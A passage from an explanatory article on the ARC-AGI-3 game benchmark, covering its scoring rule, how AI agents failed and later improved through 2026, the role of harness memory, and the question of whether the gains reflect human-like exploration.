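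The gains are modest, and the larger model became slightly less likely to solve the terminal tasks in a single attempt. The published margins of error (0.4 to 1.4 percentage points) cover random variation between attempts but not between training runs.

The agents trained on replies also kept more variety in their commands, especially in details such as file paths and options. To test whether variety alone explained the improvement, the researchers raised the commands-only agent's temperature until it was equally random, but it solved no additional tasks. Variety helps only among commands that could plausibly work, and learning what commands do seems to preserve that variety.

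### ARC-AGI-3, a test with no instructions

In tests of all these methods, the agent either knew its task or had trained on similar ones. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can discover each game's rules and goal. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so speed does not matter.

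According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers relied only on core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore can't use much of the knowledge that Dubey and colleagues hid with plain blocks, but they can still see distinct objects, which mattered most in that study. To discourage blind trial and error, the designers aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels.

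Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. The Foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by people, which does not mean that everyone solved every game.

### How the score works

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a person's. As *Schema* (2026) writes the formula, the score for a completed level is

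min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median for the people who finished that level (the slower of the middle two if their number was even). If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. The Foundation squares the ratio so that an agent cannot do well by trying everything.

Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighted twice as heavily as level 1, level 3 three times as heavily, and so on. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the human pace on the first three and then gets stuck scores

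(1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 29 per cent.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people on those three levels scores 7 per cent. An agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has finished. To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

At release, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, under an earlier rule that compared agents with the second-best of the ten people. Under the revised rule, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent. An agent could score about that much by completing only the first level, at human pace, of one six-level game in every ten.

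Simpler programs had done better in a 2025 preview contest, though on only three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58 per cent with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. Trying those actions sometimes led to a win by chance, so the network did not need to understand the game.

### Mistaking new games for familiar ones

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 recorded games to find out why GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 only 0.18 per cent. Coding agents compared each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

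The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. In a game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 guessed that it was playing Breakout, where the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, it took an object in the middle of the screen for the ball. It then used its actions to test this guess, which was based on little more than a slight resemblance. Dubey and colleagues' players made a similar mistake when they assumed that the princess was the goal, though they had better visual evidence, since the game did show a princess.

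The most common fault was to identify what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container before pouring to copy the target picture.

Winning could also strengthen a false belief. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game was really about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level was easy enough to win without knowing this. On the second level, the model kept clicking targets to fill them and never recovered.

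Under Bayes' rule, an agent with a strong but wrong prior needs several observations to correct it. Suppose an agent starts out believing that a familiar game's rules are 99 times as likely as the true rules, and each observation is three times as likely under the true rules. After four observations, it still favours the familiar game by 99 to 81. It favours the true rules only after the fifth. An agent that forgets its conclusions between actions has to repeat this reasoning every time, and may never get past its first guess.

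### What the models could remember

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, much worse than it did on other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

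The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 screens. A person needs about 50 actions for one of the later levels, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the agent finished it.

OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's private reasoning and another to replace old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games. The public games are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores, so the result does not show that the model had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.16 per cent on the hidden ones.

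Results improved further in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), where the agent keeps a memory and writes code that simulates the game's rules. It also makes a prediction with each group of actions, so playing tests its current theory. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 per cent on the public games. GPT-5.5, which could barely play with the official harness, scored 50.2 per cent and finished 118 of the 183 levels. The system changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much the code contributed.

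A game's format also affects how well a model plays it. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games, written to follow the originals' logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. This suggests that the original games were hard partly because they required visual and spatial reasoning. Short text also takes up much less of a model's memory than a grid of 4,096 cells, which could account for some of the difference.

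The Foundation is wary of custom harnesses because they can contain a person's understanding of particular games. In one of its tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't add this kind of human knowledge. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts that companies may use different settings if they report them and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

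### From 8 to 100 per cent in four months

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects, with one that also retains its reasoning and summarises long conversations. The scores below are for hidden games. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not state which harness each model used.

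| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning retained | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Memory and better models both helped raise scores. Changing the harness while keeping Astra's reasoning setting at "high" raised its score from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent. But even with the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's new Muse Spark Open, however, scored only 0.42 per cent in October.

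Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on such games without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. There is no comparable result for Astra.

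### Efficient exploration and human exploration

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan. EMPA also explored by inferring rules, but it expressed them in a language people had written for such games. Claude Opus 5 had shown some of this behaviour in July, when it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

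The official prompt published at release stated only that the model was playing a game and should win, with no list of likely rules or suggestions about what to explore. The gains therefore did not depend on a designer adding a human prior for these games, although the models had already learned a great deal of human knowledge from text. Earlier models had the same knowledge but mistook the games for Breakout, so the knowledge alone was not enough. There is strong evidence that memory helped, because the same model did far better with its reasoning retained. The evidence that rule-building helped is weaker, since ARC Prize observed it in a successful model but did not test what happened without it.

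An agent can beat people on this score without exploring as they do. The score counts actions but not their order or purpose, so two players can get the same score from different experiments. To find out whether Astra explores like a person, researchers would have to compare what Astra and people try first, which theories they test and when they give them up.

The score also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. The Foundation paid people $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, which comes to about $20 per solved game. More thinking can save money, because the model needs fewer actions. With the standard harness, Astra's run at the highest reasoning setting cost $26,098, compared with $48,090 at the medium setting. But a person who tries a few extra moves instead of working everything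 out in advance may be choosing sensibly, since pressing a key in these games takes almost no effort.
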